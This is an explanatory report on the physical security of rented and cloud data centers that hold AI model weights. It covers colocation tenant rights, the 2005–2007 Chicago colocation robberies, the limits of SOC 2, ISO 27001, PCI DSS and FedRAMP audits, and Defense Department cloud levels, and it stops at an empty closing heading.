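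A tenant can add its own card reader, but not a biometric one. The added reader can't open the door by itself, and the tenant must give Equinix two cards for it. A tenant that wants full control can ask Equinix to remove all its devices and then install its own system. The tenant is then responsible for all access to the cage, including the consequences if someone can't get in quickly enough. Even then, Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency. This is reasonable, since a fire or a leaking pipe may need attention before the tenant arrives, but it means that no tenant can fully lock Equinix out. The tenant needs its own alarm and camera to record what happens when Equinix enters.

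Equinix's standard cage camera is inside the cage and faces the door, so it shows who enters but may miss what they do at a rack. Tenants can order more cameras or have this one moved outside. They can also apply to install their own, but those must show only the tenant's space and must not use a microphone. A tenant's own cameras therefore can't watch the corridor, where someone preparing a break-in would spend most of their time. The *Rules and Regulations* of EdgeCore, a landlord that rents to large customers, also require tenants to get permission for their cameras.

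Tenants whose engineers are far away often pay the landlord's technicians to install equipment or plug in cables. Equinix calls this service "Smart Hands" and limits it to physical work without access to customer data. But the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 required physical access to a running server. Equinix's contract caps liability for a Smart Hands claim at the fee for that visit, except for fraud and certain crimes. If a hypothetical $200 visit damaged a $300,000 AI server, the tenant could ordinarily recover no more than $200. The contract also lets Equinix use subcontractors for any of its obligations. A developer should send its own people to work on machines that hold model weights, even if that slows repairs.

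A tenant in financial trouble can lose control of its servers. If it misses a payment and doesn't pay within ten days of a notice, Equinix may deny it access and stop it from removing its equipment. Once the contract ends, the tenant usually has ten days to clear the space. Equinix may then remove any equipment left behind and eventually sell what it can't return. If an AI company went bankrupt, the disks holding its weights could end up with a stranger, and encryption would protect the weights only if the keys were kept elsewhere.

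### Hyperscalers as tenants

Where Google rents space in other firms' data centers, it controls the network connections and its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors. Google applies the same regulatory standards to rented sites as to its own, according to documentation last updated in June 2024. Unless the documentation specifies otherwise, controls such as verified boot and disk encryption also apply at rented sites.

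A smaller company could not simply copy Google's arrangement. At Equinix, for example, a tenant that wanted its own biometric reader on a cage would have to take over control of all access to the cage. Google presumably has enough bargaining power to write its requirements into its leases.

Google exempts some high-performance traffic from encryption, relying on the security layers at the edge of "a Google data center". Google doesn't define that edge, so its location is unclear in rented buildings. Where other tenants use the corridors, it should be Google's own enclosure, not the building's outer wall. AWS's pages on data center controls give no comparable list for the sites it rents.

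### The Chicago robberies

Between August 2005 and October 2007, thieves got into the same Chicago colocation site four times. The operator, C I Host of Dallas, rented about 10,000 square feet on one floor of a shared eight-story building. It advertised biometric access controls, but *Insecure Servers* (Miner, 2007) reports that any tenant in the building could let a visitor in from the street. When Miner visited with a customer, the guard checked the customer's identification, ignored Miner and left them both in the server room. The company's lawyer objected to calling all four incidents robberies, because only two had involved violence or intimidation and the others were break-ins.

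Accounts of the last robbery, on October 2, 2007, conflict. Miner wrote that thieves sawed through a wall, used a Taser on an employee who responded to the alarm, and took about 20 high-end servers. The company's chief executive told Thibodeau (2008), in *Data center robbery leads to new thinking on security*, that two masked men waited for the only employee on duty, pistol-whipped him and held him for two hours. He said they used the employee's badge and PIN at the door and forced him to scan his fingerprint. By his account, thieves cut through a wall in a 2005 break-in instead, which may have taken them seven hours. But Miner found plaster dust on the hallway carpet after the 2007 robbery. In both accounts, no guard was at his post.

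Estimates of the loss also differ. Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*, put the stolen servers at $15,000, while the chief executive told Thibodeau that the equipment would cost $50,000 to $100,000 new. One customer valued his two servers and a router at $20,000, so the lowest figure is almost certainly too low. He estimated that a dozen or so customers had lost about $750,000 in equipment and business over the various incidents. Their contracts stated that C I Host was not responsible even if it was negligent.

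If the chief executive's account is right, the badge, PIN and fingerprint checks all worked. The credentials were genuine and proved who the employee was, but not that he was acting freely. C I Host later trained its staff to cooperate fully with intruders, which is right because their lives matter more than the servers. Since staff should comply when threatened, no employee should be able to open the server room alone.

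The customer who lost $20,000 worth of equipment had kept it in a locked cabinet. The thieves left cheaper servers in the same rack, which fits the company's view, reported by Miller, that they probably knew the building and its operations. Another customer lost four servers in 2006, then fastened the rest to the cabinet with metal cable and a padlock, and lost none in 2007.

C I Host was a cheap operator, and one customer thought Equinix would charge two to four times as much, so the robberies are weak evidence about the best colocation sites today. The thieves also seem to have wanted hardware to sell. A thief after model weights would have cared more about which disks held them than about which servers were expensive.

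### Who can stand outside the cage

Suppose an AI developer rents most of a colocation hall, encloses its racks in mesh and controls the lock, while several smaller tenants use the rest of the hall. The table lists the groups of people who could lawfully reach the outside of the mesh, based on Equinix's and QTS's rules and ordinary building practice.

| Group | Reason to be there | Who lets them in |
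|---|---|---|
| Landlord's engineers and technicians | Power, cooling, cabling, work for tenants | Landlord |
| Guards, some of whom may work for a contractor | Patrols and escorts | Landlord |
| Landlord's other contractors, such as electricians and cleaners | Maintenance and building work | Landlord |
| Other tenants' employees | Their own equipment | Each tenant |
| Other tenants' contractors and suppliers | Installation and repairs | Each tenant |
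| Other tenants' guests | Visits | An employee with permission to bring guests |
| People on data center tours | Viewing the site | The customer that requested the tour, subject to the landlord's rules |
| Telecom technicians | Network lines | Landlord, or a tenant |
| Auditors, insurers and public inspectors | Checks on the building | Landlord, sometimes under legal obligation |
| Representatives of the building's owner, if the landlord rents it | Rights under the lease | Landlord, as the lease requires |
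| Firefighters, police and paramedics | Emergencies | Landlord, or nobody if they have to force entry |
| The developer's own staff and contractors | The developer's equipment | The developer |

The developer chooses only the people in the last row. Guests must show government-issued identification, but Equinix lets tenants authorize employees to bring in guests who aren't registered in advance. QTS sells "stay" escorts, who remain with a visitor in the tenant's space, and "drop" escorts, who take the visitor there and leave.

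The number of people with access to a shared data center grows quickly with the number of tenants. QTS gives each customer 15 free badges. If 40 other tenants each used all 15, they alone would have 600 badge holders. Some might have access only to other floors, but the developer has no way to vet those who can enter its hall. It should assume that a hostile person can stand outside the cage's mesh, watch its staff and learn when they come and go. Solid walls would block most of this watching, and locked racks inside would add a barrier that the landlord doesn't control.

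### When one tenant leases the whole building

A customer that leases a whole building gets rid of the other tenants, with their contractors, guests and tours. No competitor can see its racks, and cables between halls no longer pass through shared corridors. The landlord's staff may still be there, however. Bishop and Kuschel (2026), in *Data Center Lease Considerations*, describe three ways to divide the work:

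- The landlord maintains everything except the tenant's own property. This suits a tenant with little experience of running data centers, but gives the landlord's engineers a reason to go almost anywhere.
- The landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant looks after its own premises. Some tenants then hire an affiliate of the landlord to run the site from day to day, which brings the landlord's people back in.
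- The tenant takes over nearly all maintenance and operations once the shell of the building is complete. Tenants often choose this to keep the landlord out.

The last arrangement is the best for model weights if the tenant can run a data center. An AI developer without that experience would have to hire an operator, whose engineers would need much the same access as the landlord's engineers. But the developer could choose the operator, set the vetting rules and, if its contract allows, replace the operator after a failure. Bishop and Kuschel recommend negotiating the right to replace an operator before signing the lease, because a landlord that earns money from the service may resist it later.

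The tenant may also take over the fence, the gate and the guards. It then has to arrange its own alarm response, including its relationship with the local police. With only one tenant on the site, an intruder no longer has to work out which hall is the right one. Many tenants try to keep their names secret, according to Bishop and Kuschel, but a very large AI campus is hard to keep anonymous.

The landlord can still affect a tenant's security after its staff have left. It may know the building's layout from construction, which is one reason some tenants limit its role in planning improvements. It may also want to sell the building. Bishop and Kuschel note that tenants sometimes seek clauses preventing a sale to a competitor, but that landlords often contest these clauses and tenants without leverage may not get them.

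If the sole tenant is a cloud company, these rights belong to it and not to the AI developers that rent its computers.

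## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits check

An AI developer that uses rented computers usually can't inspect the guards and badge readers it depends on, but it can ask for an audit report. The most common audits are SOC 2, which uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and ISO 27001, which is based on an international standard for managing information security.

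SOC 2 is an attestation. A company's management makes a written claim about its controls, which are the procedures and equipment it uses to prevent or detect problems. An independent accountant then examines the evidence and gives an opinion on the claim. The company does not receive a certificate, so the term "SOC 2 certified" is inaccurate. For ISO 27001, an outside certification body audits how a company manages information security and issues a certificate if it conforms to the standard.

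| Document | What the auditor concludes | Time covered | What a reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The controls are in place and suitably designed | One day | A long report, usually under a non-disclosure agreement |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The controls were also effective in practice | A period, often 12 months | The same, plus each test and its result |
| SOC 3 | The controls were effective | Same as the related SOC 2 | A public summary without the tests |
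| ISO 27001 certificate | The management system conforms to the standard | Three years, with yearly checks | A short document stating the scope |

### The physical criterion in SOC 2

The main SOC 2 criterion for buildings is CC6.4, which requires that a company "restricts physical access to facilities and protected information assets" to authorized people to meet its own objectives (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019). Its examples include data centers and storage for backup media.

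The AICPA adds "points of focus" to each criterion, and Cloudaware's *CC6.4 The entity restricts physical access to facilities and protected information assets* lists four for that criterion. A company should have a process for granting or changing physical access, remove access when someone no longer needs it, recover devices from people who leave, and review who has access. All four are about managing permission to enter, not the strength of walls or how quickly guards arrive.

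The audit firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes the points of focus as considerations, not additional criteria. Even so, when AICPA revised them in 2022, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might have to change their controls.

The AICPA doesn't prescribe the controls themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). One data center could meet CC6.4 with a card reader and a guard, and another with iris scanners and mantraps. Other criteria cover disk disposal and, if the company chooses to include availability, protection against fire and power failure.

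### Type 1 and Type 2

The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has the usual structure: the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, management's description of its system, and a list of criteria with the controls that address them. A Type 2 report also includes the auditor's tests of those controls, which fill nearly 40 pages of tables in a report on Equinix for the year to October 2022.

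A Type 1 report covers a single date, so a door that was locked that day may have stood open for most of the previous month. For example, the auditor BDO examined the British colocation company Telehouse "as of 28 February 2026" (Telehouse, *SOC 2 Type 1 Final Report*, 2026). This type of report suits a new site with no history to test. AWS opened a separate European cloud in January 2026 and soon afterwards announced a Type 1 report on the cloud's design and implementation (AWS, 2026).

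A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how controls operated over a period. Digital Realty's auditor, for example, examined the "operating effectiveness of controls stated in the description" throughout 2023. Management writes that description, so if it never mentions vehicle barriers, the auditor has no barrier control to test.

Even a Type 2 report goes out of date. According to AWS's *SOC*, the company issues SOC 2 reports around late May and late November, each covering 12 months that ended about two months earlier. By the time a new report appears, almost eight months have passed since the last day covered by the previous one. AWS covers the gap with a monthly "bridge letter", which a company normally writes itself, without new tests by the auditor.

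### When someone else owns the building

A company that rents its data center can include the landlord's controls in its SOC 2 report, and the auditor then tests them too. This is called the inclusive method and needs the landlord's cooperation. Under the carve-out method, the company names the landlord and lists the controls it expects the landlord to have. The auditor checks how the company monitors the landlord, such as whether it reads the landlord's own SOC 2 report, but doesn't test the landlord's controls.

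Varonis sells data security software that runs in AWS data centers. In Varonis' *Service Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report*, the auditor writes of AWS's controls that "we express no opinion on those controls." The auditor also warns that Varonis can meet some of the criteria only if AWS's controls work.

Carve-outs can form a chain. An AI developer may rent computers from a neocloud, which rents a hall from a colocation company, which rents the building from its owner. If each auditor carves out the next company, the developer could read a clean report on the neocloud and learn nothing about who guards the building. The developer needs a report from every company in the chain that controls an entrance.

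SOC 2 reports also list controls that the customer has to operate. A colocation tenant, for example, has to remove former employees from its access list, and if it forgets, that doesn't count as a failure of the data center operator's audited controls.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose a data center operator has described two controls: a manager approves every new badge before anyone activates it, and the security office deactivates a badge within one business day after its owner leaves. During the audit year, the operator activated 1,200 badges and 300 badge holders left. The numbers are invented.

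The auditor begins with new badges. She asks for a list of every activation and watches an employee run the search, because the test is worthless if problem cases are left out. She picks 25 badges at random and looks up each request. She checks that the right manager approved it before the activation date and that the badge opens only the zones requested.

To check that departing employees lose their access, the auditor picks 25 people from the HR department's list of leavers and compares each person's last day with the deactivation time in the badge system. She starts from HR's list because a list of deactivated badges would leave out any that the security office forgot to deactivate.

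The 25 approvals are all in order, but one leaver's badge kept working for nine days too long. The auditor asks why, checks whether anyone used the badge during those days, and records as an exception that the security office removed access late in 1 of 25 cases. Management can add a reply, for example that a new supervisor missed an email and has since had training.

One exception doesn't necessarily change the auditor's opinion. If a badge stayed active after its holder left the job, but a guard had collected it on the holder's last day, the auditor may conclude that the operator still met the criterion. If several badges stayed active and someone used one, the auditor might qualify the opinion, which means stating that the operator failed to meet part of the criteria. A customer with the SOC 2 report can read about the exception in either case, but a reader of the SOC 3 summary sees only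 the opinion.

### What a clean sample of 25 proves

Auditors often use samples of about 25 for controls that operate many times a year. If a share p of all badges lacks proper approval, the chance that a random sample of 25 contains no such badge is roughly:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)²⁵

| True error rate | Chance that a sample of 25 is clean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 78% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 5% | 28% |
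| 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 0.4% |

An operator that gets one badge in 20 wrong therefore has a better than one-in-four chance of a clean result. A clean sample becomes less than 5 percent likely only when the true error rate exceeds about 11 percent. In the example, roughly 130 of the 1,200 new badges could lack proper approval before a clean sample became that unlikely. For leavers, one exception in 25 is compatible, by the same 5 percent standard, with a true rate of almost 18 percent, or about 50 people.

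The auditor would need to check about 300 items to lower the limit for a clean sample from 11 percent to 1 percent. In the example, that is everyone who left. The HR and badge records are both electronic, so a computer could compare all 300 in seconds. An operator that guards model weights should run this comparison every day and give the auditor the results.

Sampling is also much better at finding common lapses than at finding a single spy. If one of the 1,200 badges belongs to a thief's accomplice, a sample of 25 has about a 2 percent chance of including it. Even then, the badge would pass the test if a manager had approved it.

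### The physical controls in ISO 27001

The 2022 edition of ISO 27001 has an annex of 93 controls, 14 of them physical.

| Control | Subject | What it means in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Security perimeters | Fences, outer walls, the edge of the server floor |
| 7.2 | Physical entry | Badges, visitor checks, the loading dock |
| 7.3 | Offices, rooms and facilities | Locked rooms, inconspicuous buildings |
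| 7.4 | Monitoring | Cameras, alarms, guards |
| 7.5 | Physical and environmental threats | Fire, flood, earthquake, deliberate attack |
| 7.6 | Work in secure areas | Supervision, limits on phones and cameras |
| 7.7 | Clear desks and screens | Papers and unlocked screens in the control room |
| 7.8 | Placement and protection of equipment | Where racks stand and who can reach them |
| 7.9 | Assets off the premises | Laptops and drives outside the building |
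| 7.10 | Storage media | Drives, from purchase to disposal |
| 7.11 | Supporting utilities | Power, cooling, telecommunications |
| 7.12 | Cabling | Protection against tapping and damage |
| 7.13 | Maintenance | Who repairs equipment, and how |
| 7.14 | Disposal or reuse | Wiping or destroying equipment |

This list covers far more of a building than CC6.4 does. Cabling and maintenance are especially relevant to model weights, because a thief could tap a cable or tamper with a server during a repair. But each control is only a sentence or so long. Control 7.1 requires a company to define and use perimeters, which could be anything from a low chain-link fence to a crash-rated wall. ISO 27002 gives more detailed advice, but it isn't mandatory.

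A company doesn't have to adopt all 14 controls. It assesses its own risks and decides which controls it needs. In a "statement of applicability", it lists those controls, explains why it needs them, records whether it has implemented them and justifies leaving out any in the annex. A hyperscaler could hardly justify leaving out entry control, but it has much more freedom in deciding how strong each control should be, because that depends on which attackers it takes seriously in its risk assessment. Companies seldom publish the statement, so outsiders generally can't tell whether those attackers include a foreign intelligence service.

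For a first ISO 27001 certificate, auditors review the company's documents and then examine how its security management system works in practice. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. They record failures to meet the standard as nonconformities. A major nonconformity blocks certification until the company fixes it, while a minor one usually requires a plan to correct it.

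Auditors may not visit every building. For a company with many similar sites under one management system, a common starting rule is to visit the square root of the number of sites in the first audit and 60 percent as many in each surveillance audit. With 100 sites, that means 10 visits in the first audit and 6 in each of the next two years, so auditors would see at most 22 sites in three years. They adjust the number for risk and for differences between sites, so a real audit may include more.

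New sites can also be added to an existing certificate. AWS's European cloud gained ISO 27001 coverage when AWS integrated it into its global management systems, and AWS didn't say in its announcement whether auditors visited the buildings. This is a legitimate way to certify a management system, but the certificate is then weak evidence about the physical controls at any particular site.

### What operators publish

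Google's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3 Report* (2019) is an older example of how public audit reports are worded. Google's management takes responsibility for defining the system's boundaries, its commitments to customers, the risks and the controls. The auditor, Ernst & Young, concludes that the controls "were effective throughout the period", giving "reasonable assurance" that Google met its commitments. In auditing, reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence.

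The report lists 39 data center locations, but its description of how Google guards them is little more than a sentence about "consistent policies and standards across all data centers for physical security". It mentions no fences, guards or cameras. EY also notes that such controls have limits, and its examples include "persistent attackers with the resources to use advanced technical means", the attackers that a developer of a leading AI model has most reason to fear.

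AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024) is similarly brief about buildings. It describes physical controls "designed to prevent unauthorized access" to customers' content and refers to a "Section III" for details. A SOC 2 report normally describes the system in Section III, so the reference probably comes from the restricted version.

The same report covers Bedrock, AWS's service for using models from Amazon and other companies, but the models themselves are "not included in the design of the controls" it describes. The models may still run in audited buildings, but a developer shouldn't cite the report as proof that AWS protects the weights of a model on Bedrock.

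### What the opinion is worth

A clean Type 2 report is good evidence that an operator had the controls it described and that they worked reasonably well over the audit period. An auditor might confirm, for example, that a fence stands where the operator says it does and that guards recorded their patrols. The auditor doesn't test whether the fence can withstand a vehicle or how long it takes to climb, so the report can't establish that the fence would stop a particular attacker.

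The war in the Gulf showed that an audited design may not cover the attack that occurs. In its 2024 report, AWS stated that even very uncommon disasters, such as fires, tornadoes or flooding, should affect only one availability zone. Iranian drone strikes took out two zones of its UAE region, which was within the report's scope. The strikes don't prove the auditor wrong, because the audited design wasn't intended to withstand a drone campaign.

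Auditors can fairly answer that most controls decay through everyday lapses, such as when a manager skips a review, a contractor keeps a badge or someone disconnects a noisy door alarm. EY warns in Google's report that compliance "may deteriorate". An operator that knows an outsider will ask for past records has a strong reason to keep them properly. Repeated audits also give customers more evidence than a single one. Four clean yearly samples of 25 make 100 items, which lowers the upper limit on the error rate from 11 percent to about 3 percent if the true rate stayed the same. Although CC6.4's points of focus are narrow, they cover the access list, where a thief with a valid badge would have to start.

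Critics object that the audited company writes its own controls and pays the auditor. Writing its own controls gives the company a reason to keep them vague, even though precise ones are better for customers. If an operator promises to review access every quarter and misses one review, the auditor records an exception, but an operator that promises only "periodic" reviews can miss the same quarter without getting an exception.

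Data center operators pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports too many failures may lose the client. An operator's SOC and ISO 27001 audits also may not be independent of each other. EY performs AWS's SOC audits, and EY CertifyPoint, a certification body in the same network, reissued AWS's ISO 27001 certificate in May 2026, according to AWS's *2026 ISO and CSA STAR certificates are now available* (2026).

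SOC 2 audits have reasonable safeguards against dishonesty, but an honest audit can still pass an operator that has modest controls and has never planned for a foreign intelligence service. Accountants have to follow independence rules, other firms review their work, and they can lose their license and reputation over a false opinion. The AICPA, not the audited company, writes the criteria. Large customers can also read the full SOC 2 report and complain about vague controls.

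A developer with valuable weights should therefore read the SOC 2 report itself, including the exceptions, the carve-outs and the exact wording of each control. It should also ask for evidence of physical intrusion testing. The results of Equinix's unannounced intrusion tests, for example, would be better evidence of how well its access controls work than an auditor's opinion.

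## What PCI DSS and FedRAMP require of a building

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 let a data center operator choose most of its own physical controls. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, and FedRAMP, the US government's program for authorizing cloud services, start from a fixed list of controls. PCI DSS also sets a minimum time for keeping some records. But these lists are meant to protect card numbers and government data, so an operator can meet every item and still leave gaps that matter for model weights.

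### PCI DSS and card data

Companies that store, process or transmit payment card data have to follow PCI DSS. Large cloud providers have their data centers assessed because some of their customers run payment systems there. Requirement 9 of the current version, 4.0.1, covers physical access. WithPCI's online copy of that part of the standard, *Requirement 9*, lists five sections.

| Section | Subject | What it means in a data center |
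|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | Procedures and responsibilities | Written rules, and staff who know they must carry them out |
| 9.2 | Entry to facilities and systems | Locks, badge readers, cameras or entry logs |
| 9.3 | Staff and visitors | Access by job, prompt removal of leavers, escorts |
| 9.4 | Media that hold card data | Storage, tracking and destruction of drives and backup tapes |
| 9.5 | Card-reading devices | Very little, since these devices are mostly in shops |

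The monitoring rules apply to "sensitive areas", which are data centers, server rooms and other places with systems that handle card data, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Are call center environments considered sensitive areas for PCI DSS Requirement 9.1.1*. The term excludes shop checkouts that have only payment terminals.

An operator must monitor the entrances and exits of sensitive areas within the cardholder data environment (CDE) with cameras, an access control system or both, according to WithPCI's *9.2.1.1 Individual physical access to sensitive areas within the CDE is monitored*. The operator must also protect this equipment from tampering, review the data and compare it with other records, and keep the data for at least three months unless the law restricts this.

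PCI DSS accepts either cameras or access control, according to advice for companies that keep less than 90 days of video in the *PCI DSS Blog Series* by CompliancePoint, a compliance firm. Google's 30-day limit on video is therefore compatible with PCI DSS as long as Google keeps its entry logs for three months. But a log is a poorer record than video because it can't show who was carrying the badge.

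Since version 4.0 of PCI DSS, companies can also meet many of the requirements with their own methods if these achieve the stated objective. For monitoring, the objective is a trustworthy record of each person's entry and exit, according to a copy of the standard on SECURITM, a Russian compliance service. An operator could presumably replace both cameras and badge logs with a new kind of sensor, and the assessor would have to devise a test for it.

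PCI DSS also requires operators to approve visitors in advance, escort them and give them badges that expire. Stanford University's *Physical Security Policy*, which applies these rules, requires visitors to return their badges when they leave. The university logs each visitor's name and firm and the employee who approved the visit, and keeps the log for at least three months. Three months is short for a building that holds model weights, since a theft can go unnoticed for longer.

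When a company no longer needs a drive that holds card data, it must either destroy the drive or make the data unrecoverable. A thorough wipe is therefore enough. Google goes further by shredding the drives it can't verify as clean.

The main weakness of PCI DSS for an AI developer is its scope. A hall that contains only AI servers handles no card data, so its doors can fall outside the assessment even if a payment system runs elsewhere in the building. The same guards and badge readers may still protect the hall, but the assessor has no particular reason to test them there. A developer should ask which halls the assessor covered.

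### How FedRAMP certifies a cloud service

FedRAMP lets US agencies rely on one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. Its requirements come from SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US standards agency NIST. FedRAMP takes the sets of controls, called baselines, in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) and adapts them for cloud services. The Low baseline applies if a breach would be expected to cause limited harm, Moderate if the harm would be serious, and High if it would be severe or catastrophic.

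In 2026, FedRAMP renamed Low, Moderate and High to Classes B, C and D and added Class A for providers that plan to achieve a higher class later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP also now grants "certification" instead of "authorization", to avoid confusion with an agency's own decision to use a service.

For Classes B to D, FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require an assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized outside assessor, completed within the three months before the application. If the assessment is older than that but no more than nine months old, the assessor can limit the review to what has changed since. Class A accepts a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, so it may add no new check of the building. The provider hires the assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in SOC 2.

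AT&T's *Physical and Environmental Protection High Impact* (2018), an older test script for the High baseline, shows how assessors check physical access. They read policies, interview staff and test whether keys, locks and card readers work. They also check that staff keep keys secure and change them when someone leaves. Assessors have to be in the building to try the card readers, which makes this better evidence than reviewing documents. As in a SOC 2 audit, however, the lock and reader tests don't measure how long the door would hold against someone with tools.

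### The physical controls in each baseline

NIST's Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) family contains 51 controls and enhancements. Enhancements are optional additions to a control and have a number in parentheses. According to FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, the Low baseline includes 10 of the 51, Moderate 19 and High 26. The table shows which baselines include the main access controls and three others that would be especially relevant to model weights.

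| Control | Low (Class B) | Moderate (Class C) | High (Class D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-2: list of people with access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PE-3: control of entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, with separate control of access to the system itself |
| PE-6: monitoring of physical access | Yes | Yes, with alarms and surveillance equipment | As Moderate, with separate monitoring of access to the system itself |
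| PE-8: visitor records | Yes | Yes | Yes, with automated upkeep and review |
| PE-16: deliveries and removals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PE-18: placement of equipment | No | No | Yes |
| PE-2(3): restricted unescorted access | No | No | No |
| PE-3(8): access control vestibules | No | No | No |
| PE-19: leakage through electromagnetic signals | No | No | No |

FedRAMP's Low baseline does not require alarms, but the operator must monitor who enters and leaves the building. The High baseline adds a second layer of access control around the system, similar to the separate checks that hyperscalers describe at their server floors. It also requires the operator to place equipment where outsiders have less opportunity to reach it.

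PE-2(3) would limit unescorted access to people with a clearance, a formal authorization or a need to know that covers all the information in the system. This rule would be nearly unworkable in a public cloud, where no technician needs to see every customer's data, but much more practical in a hall that held only one developer's weights. PE-3(8) would require vestibules to stop tailgating. PE-19 addresses spying that reconstructs data from a machine's stray signals, and it appears mainly on national security systems, according to trackr.live's *PE — Physical and Environmental Protection*.

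The High baseline also omits the enhancements for round-the-clock guards, lockable equipment casings and searches for stolen components at the perimeter. It requires less than the hyperscalers say they already do. Microsoft, for example, says it screens people for metal as they leave the server floor, and Google says it encloses some of its racks.

Controls from other families fill some of the gaps. The High baseline covers inspecting maintenance tools, resisting tampering in the supply chain and comparing computer logs with physical monitoring. These controls are useful during server repairs, when someone could attach a device to the memory. But High does not include CA-8(3), the enhancement under which testers try to get past a building's physical entry controls. It includes "red team" exercises, in which testers imitate an attacker, but does not require the testers to attempt physical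 entry.

### Values that the operator fills in

Many NIST controls have blanks called organization-defined parameters. For example, PE-2 requires an operator to review its access list at an "organization-defined frequency", and PE-3 lets the operator define the entry and exit points where it enforces access permissions. FedRAMP requires providers to fill in every blank and record the values, but its current guidance sets none of them for the PE controls.

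Suppose one operator keeps visitor records for five years and reviews them every week, while another keeps them for one month and reviews them every three months. Both have set the retention period and review frequency that PE-8 leaves blank, but the second operator deletes about two thirds of its records before anyone reviews them.

An assessor might object to such values, and an agency that reads them can refuse to use the service. Leaving blanks in the catalog lets it suit everything from a small office to a weapons laboratory, and an operator can choose stricter values than any common rule would impose. But two buildings with the same certification can differ greatly, and the public usually can't see the values. The three-month minimum in PCI DSS is too short for model weights, but it is at least the same everywhere. A developer that relies on a FedRAMP certification should ask for the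 values as well as the list of controls.

### How FedRAMP 20x changes the check

FedRAMP is moving from its older process, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog, to a faster one called 20x that depends heavily on automated evidence. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 outcomes that a provider should achieve, such as encrypting information and regularly reviewing logs. A Class C provider must check each outcome with at least two automated methods and supply six months of results. Class D requires four methods and 18 months of results.

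FedRAMP links most of these indicators to related NIST controls, but none to a PE control. It removed the remaining links to maintenance controls in October 2026. Automated tests can easily check whether a disk is encrypted, but not whether a technician had an escort.

The omission is deliberate. From the first pilot in May 2025, FedRAMP (2025) limited 20x to services that run on a cloud it had already authorized. An assessor has therefore already assessed the building under Rev5, and the service inherits the result. To claim an inherited control under FedRAMP's template for low-impact software services, the provider only has to attest that the control comes from its certified infrastructure provider.

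This avoids inspecting the same data center again for every service on a cloud, but it means that an AI company's 20x certification contains no new evidence about the building. In November 2026, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, became the first company with a full Class C certification under 20x (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). To learn about the physical security of the service, a customer has to look up the cloud it runs on. FedRAMP made this easier the same month, when its marketplace began to list the outside resources within each service's assessment and whether they are certified (FedRAMP, 2026).

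Companies that run their own physical infrastructure don't yet have a route into 20x. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, a proposal from September 2026, calls them "self-hosted". The term includes companies that rent colocation space but take full responsibility for the infrastructure, so it would cover many neoclouds as well as the hyperscalers. FedRAMP wants to reuse existing industry certifications for these companies wherever it can, but it has not said which ones. If it accepts SOC 2 or ISO 27001 for buildings, federal customers will inherit the weaknesses of those audits. However, FedRAMP also plans to compare the certifications with its Rev5 requirements and consult experienced assessors, so it could add rules where the certifications fall short.

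FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, had expected the fourth phase of 20x to focus on hyperscale infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. The September proposal instead restricted the Class D pilot to services hosted on someone else's cloud. That pilot has since slipped to January 2027, and the phase will last until at least June, according to Lazarus Alliance's *FedRAMP 20x Phase 4 Is Open* (2026).

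Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* reports that FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and plans to end existing Rev5 authorizations by December 31, 2028. If the rules for self-hosted services are late, a new company with its own data centers could temporarily have no way to apply. The 2028 date matters more for physical security because, until FedRAMP has new rules for buildings, 20x relies on Rev5 assessments of the clouds that services run on.

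### Defense Department levels and classified regions

The US Defense Department has stricter rules for its own data. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide from the agency that runs the department's networks, adds military requirements to FedRAMP's under the name "FedRAMP+". The department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified data up to Secret.

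At Level 5, the department has long required providers to physically separate federal customers from all others, although federal customers may share hardware with one another. They don't need a separate building. A provider can set aside particular servers in a region it runs for government customers, so a company's servers and a military agency's may be behind the same fence.

Level 6 requires infrastructure that is dedicated to classified work, has no connection to the public internet, and is run by staff with security clearances. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) names FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253 as the reference frameworks for Level 6. CNSSI 1253, the government's guide to choosing controls for national security systems, can require protection against stray signals, which no FedRAMP baseline includes.

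AWS opened a Top Secret cloud region for US intelligence agencies in 2014 and a Secret region in 2017. Microsoft also runs separate Azure regions for Secret and Top Secret work. Google sells a version of its cloud that works without any outside connection. Customers can install it in their own facilities, where they are responsible for physical security.

The companies disclose that these clouds are isolated from their commercial ones and operated by people with security clearances. They don't publish construction details, guard response times or the results of government inspections. The public therefore knows less about these buildings than about ordinary data centers, which are probably much less well protected.

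The classified regions are good evidence that AWS and Microsoft can operate cloud services under far stricter rules than they apply to ordinary customers, but they are not evidence that a commercial AI campus has the same protection. A commercial developer can't simply rent space in a classified region, because these regions exist for government work.

### The four audit regimes compared

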